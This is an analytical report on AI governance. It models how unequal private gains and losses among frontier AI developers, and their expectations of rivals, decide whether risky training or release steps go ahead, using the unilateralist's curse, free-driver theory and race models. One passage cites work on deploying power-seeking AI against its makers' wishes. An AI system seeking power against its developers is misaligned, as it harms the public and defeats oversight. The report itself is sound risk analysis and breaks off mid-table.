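# Unequal private stakes among AI developers and the threshold for proceeding

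## The unilateralist's curse and its assumption of a shared goal

AI companies regularly decide whether to take steps, such as training or releasing a more capable model, that may bring large benefits but may also cause harm on a very large scale. Any one of several companies can take such a step without the consent of the others or the public. Its decision depends on how dangerous it believes the step is and on what it stands to gain or lose, so two companies that agree about the danger can still choose differently. The unilateralist's curse, the best-known formal account of one party acting against the judgment of the rest, deals with mistaken beliefs and excludes private gain by assumption.

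Only a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, can build models at or near the frontier of capability. Google's parent Alphabet and Meta are listed companies whose founders control the votes. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors can legally weigh a stated mission against profit, and both have taken large sums from outside investors. xAI belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. The people who make decisions at these companies therefore have quite different claims on the proceeds if their company succeeds.

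### How the curse works

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study situations in which each of several agents can, regardless of what the others think, take a step that affects all of them. In one of their examples, twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles into the upper atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead. The global average temperature falls by almost a degree.

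The step has some true value, V*, which measures its contribution to the common good and does not depend on who takes it. No agent can observe V*. Agent i forms an estimate equal to the true value plus a random error of its own, dᵢ, and proceeds if the estimate is positive:

V* + dᵢ > 0

Since one agent is enough to take the step, the agent with the highest estimate of its value in effect decides for everybody. The highest of several estimates tends to be too high, even when each agent is equally likely to err in either direction. A harmful step therefore goes ahead if a single agent's error is large enough to hide the harm. A good step is wrongly rejected much less often, because every agent would have to be too cautious at once.

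The size of the effect is easy to work out. Take a step with a true value of −1, and let the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One agent on its own has a 16 percent chance of mistaking the step for a good one. For N independent agents the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − F(1)^N, where F(1), about 0.84, is the chance that a given agent's error stays below 1. That comes to 40 percent for three agents, 58 percent for five and 82 percent for ten. (Bostrom and colleagues put the crossing of 50 percent at four agents; the exact figure there is 49.9.)

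The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auction theory. When bidders each estimate the value of the same object, it tends to go to whoever overestimated it most, and the winner overpays. The unilateralist's curse is also related to Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that the average judgment of a large group tends towards the truth if its members' errors are independent. The curse arises because each member acts on their own judgment instead of the group's average.

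Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but points out that many institutions already limit the problem in practice. For example, a researcher who is too hopeful about a new drug molecule does little damage, because later testing is meant to find the side effects. He expects the curse to be a problem where such safeguards are missing, as with small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He thinks future artificial intelligence fits all three descriptions.

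### What the authors assume about motives

Bostrom and colleagues assume in their abstract that each agent is "purely motivated by an altruistic concern for the common good". They do this deliberately, because nobody would be surprised if some selfish agents harmed the group. The result is interesting because well-meaning agents with unbiased judgment harm it too. But the assumption limits the model's scope. The curse can explain why a developer proceeds against its peers' wishes only if the developer and its peers share the same goal.

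*The Unilateralist's Curse* discusses agents with other aims only briefly, mostly in notes. An earlier version (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) observes that a self-interested agent can make the wrong decision for the common good, either because its interest conflicts with the common good or because it overestimates what the step is worth to itself. The paper models neither case. Another note, on the game theory of the problem, states the assumption more strictly: "all agents share a single utility function". This excludes some altruistic agents as well as self-interested ones. A developer may be entirely altruistic and still not share its peers' V* if it sincerely gives more weight than they do to future medical cures and less to present safety.

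Some of the examples fit the assumption loosely. The clearest case of a bad unilateral decision in the 2016 paper is that of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 and started a plague. The paper quotes his reasons, and one of them, "a spot of hunting", is a private pleasure. The paper also discusses the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. This is the curse in reverse, since one pessimist is enough to block action. It grants that some vetoes presumably reflect national interests, while others may reflect different views of the common good, and notes that governments often defend their vetoes by appeal to the common good. Stated reasons are therefore a poor guide to which kind of veto a government has cast. Armstrong gives a similar case from science. When critics challenged experiments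 that could make flu viruses more dangerous, the researchers argued from the value of knowledge but also defended their own line of work.

### The same estimate with unequal stakes

Dropping the assumption of a shared goal requires a few definitions. A developer proceeds if it takes a given step and refrains if it does not take it now. A catastrophe is the very bad outcome the developers are worried about. It may be extinction or a large but bounded harm, and the arithmetic below is the same for both. The shared estimate, p, is the probability of catastrophe that all the developers accept. A developer's stake is what it gains if the step succeeds, G, and what it loses if the step ends in catastrophe, L, each compared with refraining.

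Suppose developers A, B and C all correctly estimate the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent. Each would lose 100 in a catastrophe. They differ only in how much they would gain from success, perhaps because C's founder owns most of the company while the people who run A and B own little of theirs. The figures are illustrative.

| Developer | Gain if the step succeeds (G) | Loss in a catastrophe (L) | Expected result at p = 10% |
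|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 100 | −8.2 |
| B | 5 | 100 | −5.5 |
| C | 25 | 100 | +12.5 |

C's result is 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 100, or 12.5, so C proceeds, although A and B would rather it did not. If these three were the only parties affected, and their gains and losses could be added on a common scale, the step would have an expected value of −1.2 for the group. A bad step goes ahead, as in the original model, but here estimation error, the gap between an actor's estimate and the true figure, is zero for all three.

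The developers here share an estimate of the probability of catastrophe but differ in their thresholds. A developer's threshold is the highest probability of catastrophe at which it still prefers to proceed, which is G divided by the sum of G and L when it has no rivals to consider. The social threshold is the same quantity calculated from the gains and losses of everyone affected. In the original model, all the agents have, in effect, the social threshold, and they differ in their estimates. An outsider who saw only that two developers refrained and one proceeded could not tell whether they differed in their estimates or their thresholds.

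### Why the remedies need a common aim

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that an agent in such a situation should become less likely to act alone, by enough that the group would no longer take too many bad steps if everyone did the same. They admit that the historical record poses a problem for this principle. For example, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have kept silent had he deferred to the others with access to them. They reply that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a little excess boldness did them good.

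A more basic limit is that the principle, as worded, applies only to an agent "acting out of concern for the common good", and Developer C is not such an agent. One could still urge C to follow the principle, but each of the paper's three methods for putting it into practice works by helping an agent get what it already wants.

Sharing information is the simplest of them. If the agents disagree only about V*, pooling their data and reasoning should bring their estimates together. Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational agents cannot disagree about a probability if they start from the same prior beliefs and have common knowledge of one another's conclusions. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real disagreements are resolved so easily. A, B and C have no such disagreement to resolve. If they opened all their files to each other, p would stay at 10 percent and C's expected gain at 12.5. Pooling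 reduces estimation error, which matters a good deal when estimates vary, but it does not change the stakes. Divergent aims also make pooling less reliable, because A has a reason to make the evidence look worse than it is, and C has a reason to make it look better.

An agent can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Its decision matters only if everyone else has refrained, and their restraint is evidence that the step is bad, so it should require a higher estimate of the step's value before acting. Careful bidders in an auction lower their bids for the same reason. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if the true value and the errors both follow standard normal distributions, an agent should act only on an estimate above 0.54 when there are two agents and above 1 when there are four, rather than on any estimate above zero, as a naive agent would. Well-meaning agents who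 reason carefully enough therefore largely escape the curse, though Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people reason this way.

This correction depends on what a developer can learn from the restraint of others. Auction theorists distinguish sales in which the object is worth the same to every bidder, such as the drilling rights to an oil field, from sales in which its value differs from bidder to bidder, such as a painting that each would hang at home. A low rival bid for the drilling rights suggests that the field is worth less, while a low rival bid for the painting shows only that someone else likes it less. C is in the position of the art buyer. A and B refrain because they have little to gain, so C learns nothing from their restraint about whether the step is worth taking for C.

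The remaining method is deference. Agents keep their own opinions but let the group decide, through existing laws, a majority vote, or even an arbitrary rule that the tallest member chooses. This is reasonable for altruists with a common aim, because they all care about being right and the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. Even the tallest-decides rule works for them, because any member's error is as likely to be too low as too high, so it hardly matters who decides. Among A, B and C, however, the choice of decider matters very much. If C is the tallest, the step goes ahead. If they vote, C loses by two to one and gives up an expected 12.5 by complying, and it has no reason to think that the majority has seen something it missed. C may comply because a law compels it or because the others pay it to, but not out of respect for their judgment.

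Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among only those able to take the step leaves out people who judged it harmful and so never built up the capacity. Private stakes presumably affect who can vote in the same way. Developing a frontier model is very expensive, and those who expected to gain little from success had less reason to try, so the developers voting would mostly be parties who stand to gain more than the public does. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss, without settling, whether to give everyone affected a vote. Doing so would change the result more when interests differ than when only estimates differ.

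### Theories that start from different interests

Other writers have dropped the shared goal and kept the rest of the setting. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, also considers cooling the planet, which he estimates might cost around eight billion dollars a year, an amount one medium-sized economy could afford. He describes a country that acts because it is in danger, such as Bangladesh facing inundation, and imposes side effects on others who would be better off without them. He calls this a "free-driver" problem, the counterpart of free-riding. The country need not be wrong about anything to act this way, because it has more to gain than the others.

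Weitzman also proposes a vote, but his version assumes that countries' interests conflict. More cooling requires a supermajority, and its size depends on how much worse too much cooling is than too little. In his model, this rule produces the best outcome for the group without side payments. He calls the work exploratory and its assumptions very strong. Countries would also still have to accept a result that went against them.

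*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) comes closer to AI. In its model, players choose how far to restrain a risky technology, and the least restrained player determines the probability of a catastrophe that harms every player equally. The players agree on how risk rises as restraint falls, but differ in how much they value winning. Polborn finds that the player who values winning most is the only one who determines which shared levels of restraint can last, because that player is the first to be tempted to loosen them. This player has the same role as the most optimistic agent in the unilateralist's curse.

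Adding agents has different effects in the two models, though. It always makes the unilateralist's curse worse, because each new agent might make a large error. In Polborn's model, if even the keenest player values winning less than it fears the catastrophe, the pressure to relax restraint is greatest with two competitors. It weakens as others join, because a small relaxation then has less effect on who wins. Reducing the number of developers would therefore lower the risk from independent errors, but on Polborn's assumptions it could increase the pressure to relax restraint unless only one developer remained.

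## Working out each developer's threshold and who decides

Like Polborn's keenest player, Developer C has private stakes that determine the outcome for everyone else. To find the developer in that position, an analyst needs to calculate each company's threshold, which takes only two numbers, its gain and its loss. Deciding what those numbers should measure is harder than the arithmetic.

### Fixing the step and the alternative

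A threshold applies to a particular step, such as training a model with ten times as much computing power, starting in January. People can estimate the risk of that step, and a company can accept or reject it. "Building superintelligence" is too vague to have a threshold, since nobody can say how risky it is without knowing who would do it, when and how.

A developer's threshold depends just as much on what refraining would mean. It might mean never taking the step, or taking it a year later after more safety work, and a developer can prefer proceeding now to one of these but not to the other. Suppose C would gain 20 from success and lose 80 in a catastrophe, both compared with never taking the step, and the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent. (These figures, like all those for A, B and C, are invented.) The expected value of proceeding is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = 10, so C would rather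 proceed than never take the step.

Suppose that waiting a year would reduce C's gain by a tenth, to 18, but would cut the risk to 6 percent. Waiting is worth 0.94 × 18 − 0.06 × 80, or about 12, so C waits. It would proceed at once only if the delay reduced its gain by more than about a fifth. A company that refuses to stop permanently may therefore still agree to a pause.

### Deriving the threshold

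A developer that proceeds gains G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, while refraining counts as zero. The developer therefore proceeds if

(1 − p) × G > p × L

Adding p × G to both sides gives G > p × (G + L), so the developer proceeds if

p < G / (G + L)

The right-hand side is its threshold. If the alternative is never taking the step, C's threshold is 20 / (20 + 80), or 20 percent. If the alternative is a year's delay, which is worth 12 to C, then C must subtract 12 from its gain and add 12 to its loss. Its gain is then about 8, its loss about 92 and its threshold about 8 percent, which is below the 10 percent risk of going ahead now.

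The formula applies only when G and L are both positive. A developer that gains nothing from success never proceeds. A developer always proceeds if a catastrophe would leave it no worse off than refraining would, as could happen if it expected a rival to cause the same catastrophe anyway.

Doctors can use a version of the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard model, due to Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1 / (1 + B/H). Here B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the harm of treating someone who does not, each compared with leaving the patient untreated. The developer's probability of success corresponds to the doctor's probability of disease. Replacing B with G and H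 with L gives a required probability of success of L / (G + L), so the developer can accept a probability of catastrophe of up to G / (G + L).

Doctors have not used the model widely, because its thresholds usually look implausibly far from the ones they apply in practice. Djulbegovic and colleagues offer several explanations, including that people often do not maximize expected value and that the original model left out the patient's values. Their revised version multiplies the harm of treatment by the weight the patient gives it relative to the disease, so a patient who minds the harm twice as much has twice the threshold. Likewise, two founders with identical shareholdings can have different thresholds if one cares more about money or is less afraid of death. A threshold calculated from a company's accounts alone is therefore a rough guess at what its leaders would accept.

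### The three developers and society

The thresholds of A, B and C are easiest to read off when each developer's gain and loss are scaled to add up to 100. In the earlier example, C had a gain of 25 and a loss of 100, which become 20 and 80. A's figures round to 2 and 98, and B's to 5 and 95. The last row adds invented figures for society as a whole.

| | Gain (G) | Loss (L) | Threshold | Expected result at p = 10% |
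|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 98 | 2% | −8 |
| B | 5 | 95 | 5% | −5 |
| C | 20 | 80 | 20% | +10 |
| Society | 1 | 99 | 1% | −9 |

If the developers all estimate the risk at 10 percent, only C proceeds, and as before, nobody has made a mistake. But C's stakes decide the outcome only when the estimated risk is between 5 and 20 percent. At 4 percent, B would proceed even if C dropped out, at 1.5 percent A would too, and above 20 percent nobody would.

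Each row has its own scale, but multiplying a developer's gain and loss by the same number leaves its threshold unchanged. An analyst can therefore compare two founders' thresholds without knowing whether one founder feels gains and losses more strongly than the other. The social threshold is harder to calculate because it requires a common scale. It is the average of all the individual thresholds, weighted by the size of each person's stake, G + L. If society's threshold is 1 percent and all three developers' thresholds are higher, many other people's thresholds must be lower. Those people would lose as much as anyone in a catastrophe and have little to gain from the step.

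Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows that such a gap can arise with only two players. He models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every cognitive task a person can. Each player counts only its own loss from a global disaster, which is half of their combined loss, so even a player that takes its own ruin fully into account deploys sooner than would be best for both. Similarly, if just one other person would lose 98 in a catastrophe and gain nothing from Developer A's success, the threshold for the pair would be 2 / 198, about half of A's own. According to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), deploying a system that might seek power against its makers' wishes can also be rational for one actor and still very bad in expectation for society.

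### Common errors

A developer's threshold depends on the ratio of its gain to its loss, so doubling the gain raises the threshold by the same amount as halving the loss. Suppose an established company would gain 200 from a step and lose 9,800 in a catastrophe, while a start-up would gain 1 and lose 4. The established company's gain is 200 times as large, but its threshold is 2 percent and the start-up's is 20 percent. Ranking developers by gain reliably gives the right order only if they all have the same amount to lose. That might be roughly true of a catastrophe that killed everybody, but it is unlikely to be true of one that bankrupted some companies and spared others.

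Another error is to measure a developer's gain against its present position instead of against what would happen if it refrained. If a company is worth 100 today and would be worth 150 after a successful step or 140 without it, the gain from the step is 10. This matters most for whoever is in the lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence, at an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. For some parameter values, the state that is ahead pauses and the one behind races, although the risk and the cost of a catastrophe are the same for both. The leader is likely to win even if it pauses, so racing adds little, while racing gives the state behind a small chance to overtake.

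Roussel and colleagues avoid a third problem, mixed units, by setting the value of winning safely at 1 and expressing the harm of a catastrophe as a multiple of it. On that scale, and with no rival to consider, a state facing a 15 percent risk would race if it thought a catastrophe less than about 5.7 times as bad as winning safely was good. Analysts who record gains in dollars and losses in lives cannot make this comparison. Converting everything to dollars does not solve this either, since a founder's second hundred billion dollars presumably changes their life much less than the first.

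The choice of unit can decide the result. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones weighs faster economic growth from AI against a risk of human extinction. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that every doubling adds the same amount, a gamble with a 1-in-3 chance of extinction is acceptable in his models. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough that wellbeing has a ceiling, the acceptable risk drops to about 2 percent or less. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a similar split for a risk that builds up as consumption grows. When the value of extra consumption falls faster than in the logarithmic case, a social planner tolerates very little risk of extinction, however much AI speeds up growth. Otherwise the planner tolerates much more, and the amount depends on how fast growth would be.

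An analyst can also easily count the same risk twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues found this in medicine, where doctors sometimes define a disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot. The event then affects both the probability of disease and the value of treating it. An analyst of AI companies could make the same mistake by using a company's market value as its gain from success. Investors may already have discounted the shares for the chance of disaster, and multiplying by 1 − p would discount them again.

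### Why the highest threshold decides

The step goes ahead whenever the shared estimate is below the highest threshold among the developers who can take it alone. The other thresholds have no effect. Adding another such developer can raise the highest threshold but never lower it.

A simple calculation shows how fast it might rise. Suppose each developer's ratio of gain to loss is an independent draw from a lognormal distribution, which suits quantities that differ by multiples. If the median ratio is 0.02 and the standard deviation of its natural logarithm is 1, about two-thirds of developers have ratios between 0.007 and 0.054. The highest of five draws from a normal distribution averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of ten averages 1.54. With five developers, the typical highest ratio is therefore 0.02 × e^1.16, or 0.064, which gives a threshold of 6 percent.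 The last column below gives the chance that at least one developer has a threshold above 10 percent.

| Number of developers | Typical highest threshold | Chance that someone proceeds at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% |
| 5 | 6% | 20% |
| 10 | 8.5% | 36% |

The spread of stakes matters more here than the number of developers. Doubling the number of developers from ten to twenty raises the typical highest threshold from 8.5 to 11.5 percent, while keeping ten and doubling the log standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises it to 30 percent. In reality the draws would not be independent. A newcomer with the same kinds of investors and products as the existing companies would probably have a similar ratio and change the highest threshold little, but one with an unusual owner or little to lose could change it a great deal.

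Developers take too many risky steps if the highest private threshold is above the social one, and too few if it is below. If the social threshold is 1 percent, C is far too willing to proceed. If it is 33 percent, as in Jones's logarithmic case, C would turn down steps with a 25 percent risk that society as a whole would accept. Developers could be too cautious if most of the benefit of AI went to other people, such as patients cured by new drugs. They are too bold only if their share of the gain is larger than their share of the loss.

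### The free driver in theory and in the laboratory

Weitzman's analysis of cooling the planet follows the same rule, except that nations choose an amount instead of yes or no. In his model each nation has a preferred amount of reflective particles in the stratosphere, and any nation can add more at no cost. The total therefore ends up at the highest preferred amount, and Weitzman calls the nation that prefers it the "dominant free driver". AI fits the same pattern if developers face a long series of steps that differ only in their risk. A would take steps with a risk below 2 percent, B below 5 percent and C below 20 percent, so everyone is exposed to steps as risky as C is willing to take.

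Weitzman also works out how far this is from the best outcome. He assumes that each person is harmed in proportion to the gap between the actual amount of cooling and the amount they prefer. If too much cooling is three times as bad as too little, only about a quarter of people would prefer the best amount or less. Even so, he allows that the free driver's choice may be better for the world than no cooling.

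*Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on students at the University of Bologna. Each of the six sessions had 24 students, working in teams of two. Each team had a fixed ideal level of 2, 6 or 10 for its group's total "production" (the instructions never mentioned climate). In each round, a team received 150 units of play money, later exchanged for cash, and chose how much to produce, up to 15. Each unit a team produced cost it 4, and each unit of difference between the group's total and the team's ideal cost it 10. A team with an ideal of 10 therefore gained 6 from each unit it added until the total reached 10, regardless of the effect on other teams.

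The teams played ten rounds in pairs and then fifteen in groups of six, with two teams at each ideal. A group of six would have earned the most by producing a total of 6. Theory predicted that groups would produce 10 and earn 87 percent of the maximum. On average, they produced 9.8 and earned 82 percent. The two teams with the highest ideal produced 86 percent of the total and still earned the most, about 115 each per round, compared with 70 for the teams with the lowest ideal.

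These results are strong evidence that people in this position do what the theory predicts, and they suggest that sympathy for the losers does little to restrain them. Abatayo and colleagues note that their students were less generous than players in many "dictator games", where one person decides how to share money with another. They suggest that this may be because teams made the decisions, everyone started with a substantial sum and the game was repeated. Companies resemble the students at least in deciding as teams. But teams in the experiment knew exactly how each total would affect everybody's earnings, so nobody had to weigh a small chance of disaster. The sums were also small, about 20 euros per student for two hours.

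*Solar Geoengineering, Free‑Driving and Conflict* later reported a weaker effect in an experiment that included players with unequal endowments. Players deployed too much in every version, but slightly less when endowments were unequal, although Abatayo and colleagues had suggested that differences in wealth might make free-driving worse. On average, the free drivers also deployed less than theory predicted. The highest threshold is therefore better treated as an upper limit on what the keenest developer will do than as an exact forecast.

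Weitzman assumes that nobody can undo what the free driver has done, but in half of their sessions Abatayo and colleagues let teams cancel others' production by producing negative amounts. In groups of six, the average total was then 5.97, very close to the group's best level of 6, but totals varied widely from round to round. The total was exactly 6 in only 4.4 percent of rounds, zero or less in about 23 percent, and 15 or more in about 16 percent. Group earnings fell to 34 percent of the maximum, and even the teams with the middle ideal, whose preferred total matched the average, earned less than they did without this option. A developer that could damage a rival's work after the fact, for instance by sabotage, would have a similar power to undo what the rival had done, which is a much worse way to restrain a rival than being able to stop the step beforehand.

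### When someone can block the step

The highest threshold determines the outcome only if the developer that has it can act without anyone's help or permission. Training a frontier model requires chips, data centers and money, and may require a license. Anyone who controls something the developer needs has a veto. When several parties must all agree, the lowest threshold among them determines the outcome instead, as it does among the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

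Most real cases combine the two rules. For each thing the step requires, the most willing provider decides, because the developer can go to whoever says yes. Across the requirements, the least willing of these providers decides, because the developer needs every requirement met. The figures below are again invented.

| What the step needs | Thresholds of those who can provide it | Highest |
|---|---|---|
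| A developer | A 2%, B 5%, C 20% | 20% |
| Data centers | two cloud companies, 3% and 30% | 30% |
| Chips | one supplier, 12% | 12% |

The step goes ahead if its risk is below every figure in the last column, so the limit is 12 percent, set by the chip supplier's stakes. At a risk of 10 percent, C still proceeds even though the cautious cloud company refuses, because C can rent from the other one. If a regulator that shared society's threshold of 1 percent also had to approve the step, the limit would fall to 1 percent and C would have to stop.

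Blocking parties need the same analysis as developers, since they have their own gains and losses. A chip supplier might profit from the step whichever developer takes it, so its threshold could be higher than any of its customers'. But if it has more orders than it can fill, it gains almost nothing by supplying C, because it could sell the same chips to someone else. Its threshold is then close to zero, however profitable the chip business is. An investor with shares in several AI companies may be in a similar position if money withheld from one would go to another.

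A veto can also stop steps that would be worth taking. If a step has a 0.5 percent risk and society's threshold is 1 percent, one indispensable supplier with a threshold of 0.2 percent would block it. Adding parties with a veto tends to lower the lowest threshold, just as adding developers tends to raise the highest. A veto works only if its holder learns of the step in time and has authority over it. A cloud company might not know what a customer is training, and a regulator in one country cannot stop a developer from building the same model in another.

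## Adding what rivals are expected to do

Unless a regulator or an indispensable supplier stops Developer C, it will probably proceed, and A and B have to decide how to respond. The thresholds so far assume that nothing happens if a developer refrains. A turns down a 10 percent risk because it has little to gain and expects to avoid the danger by holding back. But if C goes ahead, A faces the same danger and has also given up its own gain. Restraint is then worth less to A, so A's threshold rises.

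### How an eager rival raises the others' thresholds

The rival's move, q, is the probability that another developer takes the step if this one refrains. G and L now compare each outcome with nobody taking the step. Suppose, to begin with, that the risk is p whoever goes ahead, that a developer that proceeds gets its full gain if the step succeeds, and that a rival's success brings it nothing. Proceeding is worth (1 − p) × G − p × L, as before. Refraining used to be worth zero but now has a cost, because with probability q × p a rival causes the catastrophe anyway. The developer proceeds if

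(1 − p) × G − p × L > −q × p × L

Restraint can prevent only (1 − q) × L of the loss, so the threshold becomes

G / (G + (1 − q) × L)

The table applies this to the invented stakes of the three developers.

| | Threshold at q = 0 | At q = 0.5 | At q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 3.9% | 16.9% |
| B | 5% | 9.5% | 34.5% |
| C | 20% | 33.3% | 71.4% |

If A and B think C is equally likely to proceed or refrain, their thresholds stay below their shared 10 percent estimate of the danger, and both refrain. If they are 90 percent sure that C will proceed, both proceed too, although neither has more to gain and their estimate of the danger hasn't changed. B switches once q, the probability that C proceeds, passes 53 percent, and A switches once it passes 82 percent.

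C can also influence A indirectly, through B. Suppose everyone thinks C is 60 percent likely to proceed. That alone would not lead A to proceed, because its threshold is then 4.9 percent, but B's is 11.6 percent, so B does proceed. If A knows this, its q rises from 60 to 100 percent, and A proceeds too.

Developers who suspect each other can take a step that none of them would take alone. At a risk of 25 percent, C would refrain if it had no rivals, but it proceeds if it thinks there is more than a 25 percent chance that someone else will. The highest stand-alone threshold is therefore a reliable limit on the risk developers will take only when they trust each other to refrain. The race may also continue if C drops out. At a 10 percent risk, A and B may each go ahead because they expect the other to, although both would prefer that neither did.

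### What a rival's success is worth

A rival's success usually does affect the developers that held back. The rival payoff, R, is what a developer receives when a rival takes the step and it succeeds. Including it changes the threshold to

(G − q × R) / (G − q × R + (1 − q) × L)

Suppose B would lose 5 if C succeeded, perhaps because C would take B's customers. With q at 0.5, B's threshold is 7.5 / (7.5 + 47.5), or 13.6 percent, instead of 9.5 percent. B now follows even if C has only an even chance of proceeding. A developer that cares about relative gains, valuing success partly for the lead over a rival, can have a negative R even if it loses no money.

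R can also be positive. If B would gain 4 from C's success, perhaps because it owned shares in C, its threshold at q = 0.9 would be 12.8 percent instead of 34.5 percent. If R equals G, the threshold is G / (G + L) for any q. The risk that someone else will get there first gives a developer no reason to hurry if it does not mind who succeeds. The altruists in the unilateralist's curse are in this position, since the step has the same value to them whoever takes it. An eager developer makes the others more willing to proceed only if they would gain more from their own success than from its success.

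### When joining adds to the danger

Developers sometimes defend a dangerous step by saying that someone else will take it anyway. If q is 1 and R is less than G, the formula gives a threshold of 100 percent, which would mean the developer should proceed at any risk short of certain catastrophe. This result assumes that the total risk stays the same however many developers take the step.

Suppose that C is certain to proceed, that its success is worth nothing to the others, and that the risk is 10 percent if C acts alone and 12 percent if another developer joins. If A joins, it has an 88 percent chance of gaining 2, for an expected gain of 1.76. Its expected loss from the two additional percentage points of risk is 0.02 × 98, or 1.96, so A refrains. B's expected gain is 4.4 and its expected loss from the added risk is 1.9, so B joins.

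More generally, a developer compares its expected gain with the extra risk multiplied by its loss. It will accept added risk up to its stand-alone threshold, G / (G + L), multiplied by the probability that the rival's step would have been safe. If C is certain to proceed at a 10 percent risk, that limit is 1.8 percentage points for A and 4.5 for B. The stand-alone thresholds therefore still matter when a rival is certain to proceed, but they apply to the risk a developer would add.

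B's decision also depends on its chance of winning. If B joins with only an even chance of being the one that profits, its expected gain falls from 4.4 to 2.2, only slightly more than its loss of 1.9. With a one-in-three chance, B refrains.

How much risk a second developer adds depends partly on whether both face the same hazard. Polborn notes that physicists building the American atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project worried that an explosion might ignite the air or the sea. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, wrote that Nazi rule would be better than a chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind". He later accepted a limit of about three in a million, though Polborn calls the idea that anyone could bound the risk so exactly "pure fantasy". But if the air could burn, a German bomb would have ignited it too, so someone certain that Germany would test a similar bomb would have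 added no risk by testing first.

AI developers that train similar models by similar methods may share a hazard in this way. If their mistakes are instead independent, two steps that each carry a 10 percent risk have a combined risk of 19 percent. The second step then adds nine points, which is more than either A or B would accept. Whether B follows C may therefore depend on the technical question of how far their dangers overlap.

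A developer might also believe that taking part makes everyone safer, because it would finish first and take more care than its rivals. Tan calls this incentive the "saviour premium" and calculates it as the reduction in risk multiplied by the loss from a catastrophe. If A expected to lower the risk from 10 to 8 percent by getting ahead of C, the premium would be 1.96, more than A expects to gain from success. The premium is largest for those who fear catastrophe most, so the most worried developers may have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan reads public statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI as versions of this reasoning. They cannot all be right that their own company is the safest, so at least some of this incentive must come from mistaken estimates.

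### A loss that cancels out

In Tan's main result, two players race to deploy AGI. The leader pays a cost I to deploy and wins a prize V if the AI is safe, while the follower gets little or nothing. If the AI is unsafe, each loses D. The expected loss is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out when the player compares the two. Each player therefore prefers to lead whenever the expected prize exceeds the cost of deployment, however bad a catastrophe would be.

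Suppose, for illustration, that deployment costs 10, that the AI has a 90 percent chance of being safe and that a catastrophe would cost each player 980. A player would rather lead than follow if the prize is above about 11. But deployment is better than no deployment for the leader only if the prize is above 120, and for both players together only if it is above 229. Between 11 and 120, players deploy at an expected loss to themselves, and Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Doubling the loss from a catastrophe raises the top of the range to 229 but leaves the bottom at 11. A worse catastrophe therefore makes deployment less worthwhile without making the players more reluctant to deploy. For the same reason, Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless governments responded by changing what the players stand to gain or lose.

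In this report's notation, Tan sets q at 1 and assumes that a second developer adds no risk. The loss drops out of the formula only if both conditions hold. If A thought there was a one-in-five chance that no one would take the step if it held back, a fifth of its loss would return to the formula and its threshold would be about 9 percent, just below the shared estimate. Setting q at 1 suits the last weeks of a close race better than a decision about a training run that few companies could begin this year.

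Tan also gives both players the same loss, but the result does not depend on this. Each player compares its own loss as leader with its own loss as follower, so A's loss could be ten times C's and each would still cancel out of its own player's comparison. The result does depend on whether a developer loses more by causing the catastrophe than by merely suffering it, as it would if the law held it liable. Tan calculates that a private penalty of 2D would make a winner-takes-all leader as cautious as the two players would jointly want. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025), an earlier draft, had a formula that gave a penalty of zero for the same case. This was evidently a mistake, since the draft's own equations imply that it takes a penalty of D to stop the leader from deploying at an expected loss to itself.

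### Racing with fewer precautions

Developers also choose how carefully to take a step. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. A team receives 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's "enmity" towards the others. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than disaster.

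Converting the scale gives enmity as e = (G − R) / (G + L), which equals the stand-alone threshold when a rival's success brings the team nothing. In that case, A's enmity would be 0.02, B's 0.05 and C's 0.20. A team can therefore have some enmity without hating anyone, as long as it would rather have the prize itself.

The following risks of disaster are calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with maximum capability set to 0.5. At this setting, the most skilled team's advantage over the least skilled is worth as much as dropping half of all precautions.

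| Enmity of every team | Three teams, capabilities unknown | Five teams, capabilities unknown | Three teams, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
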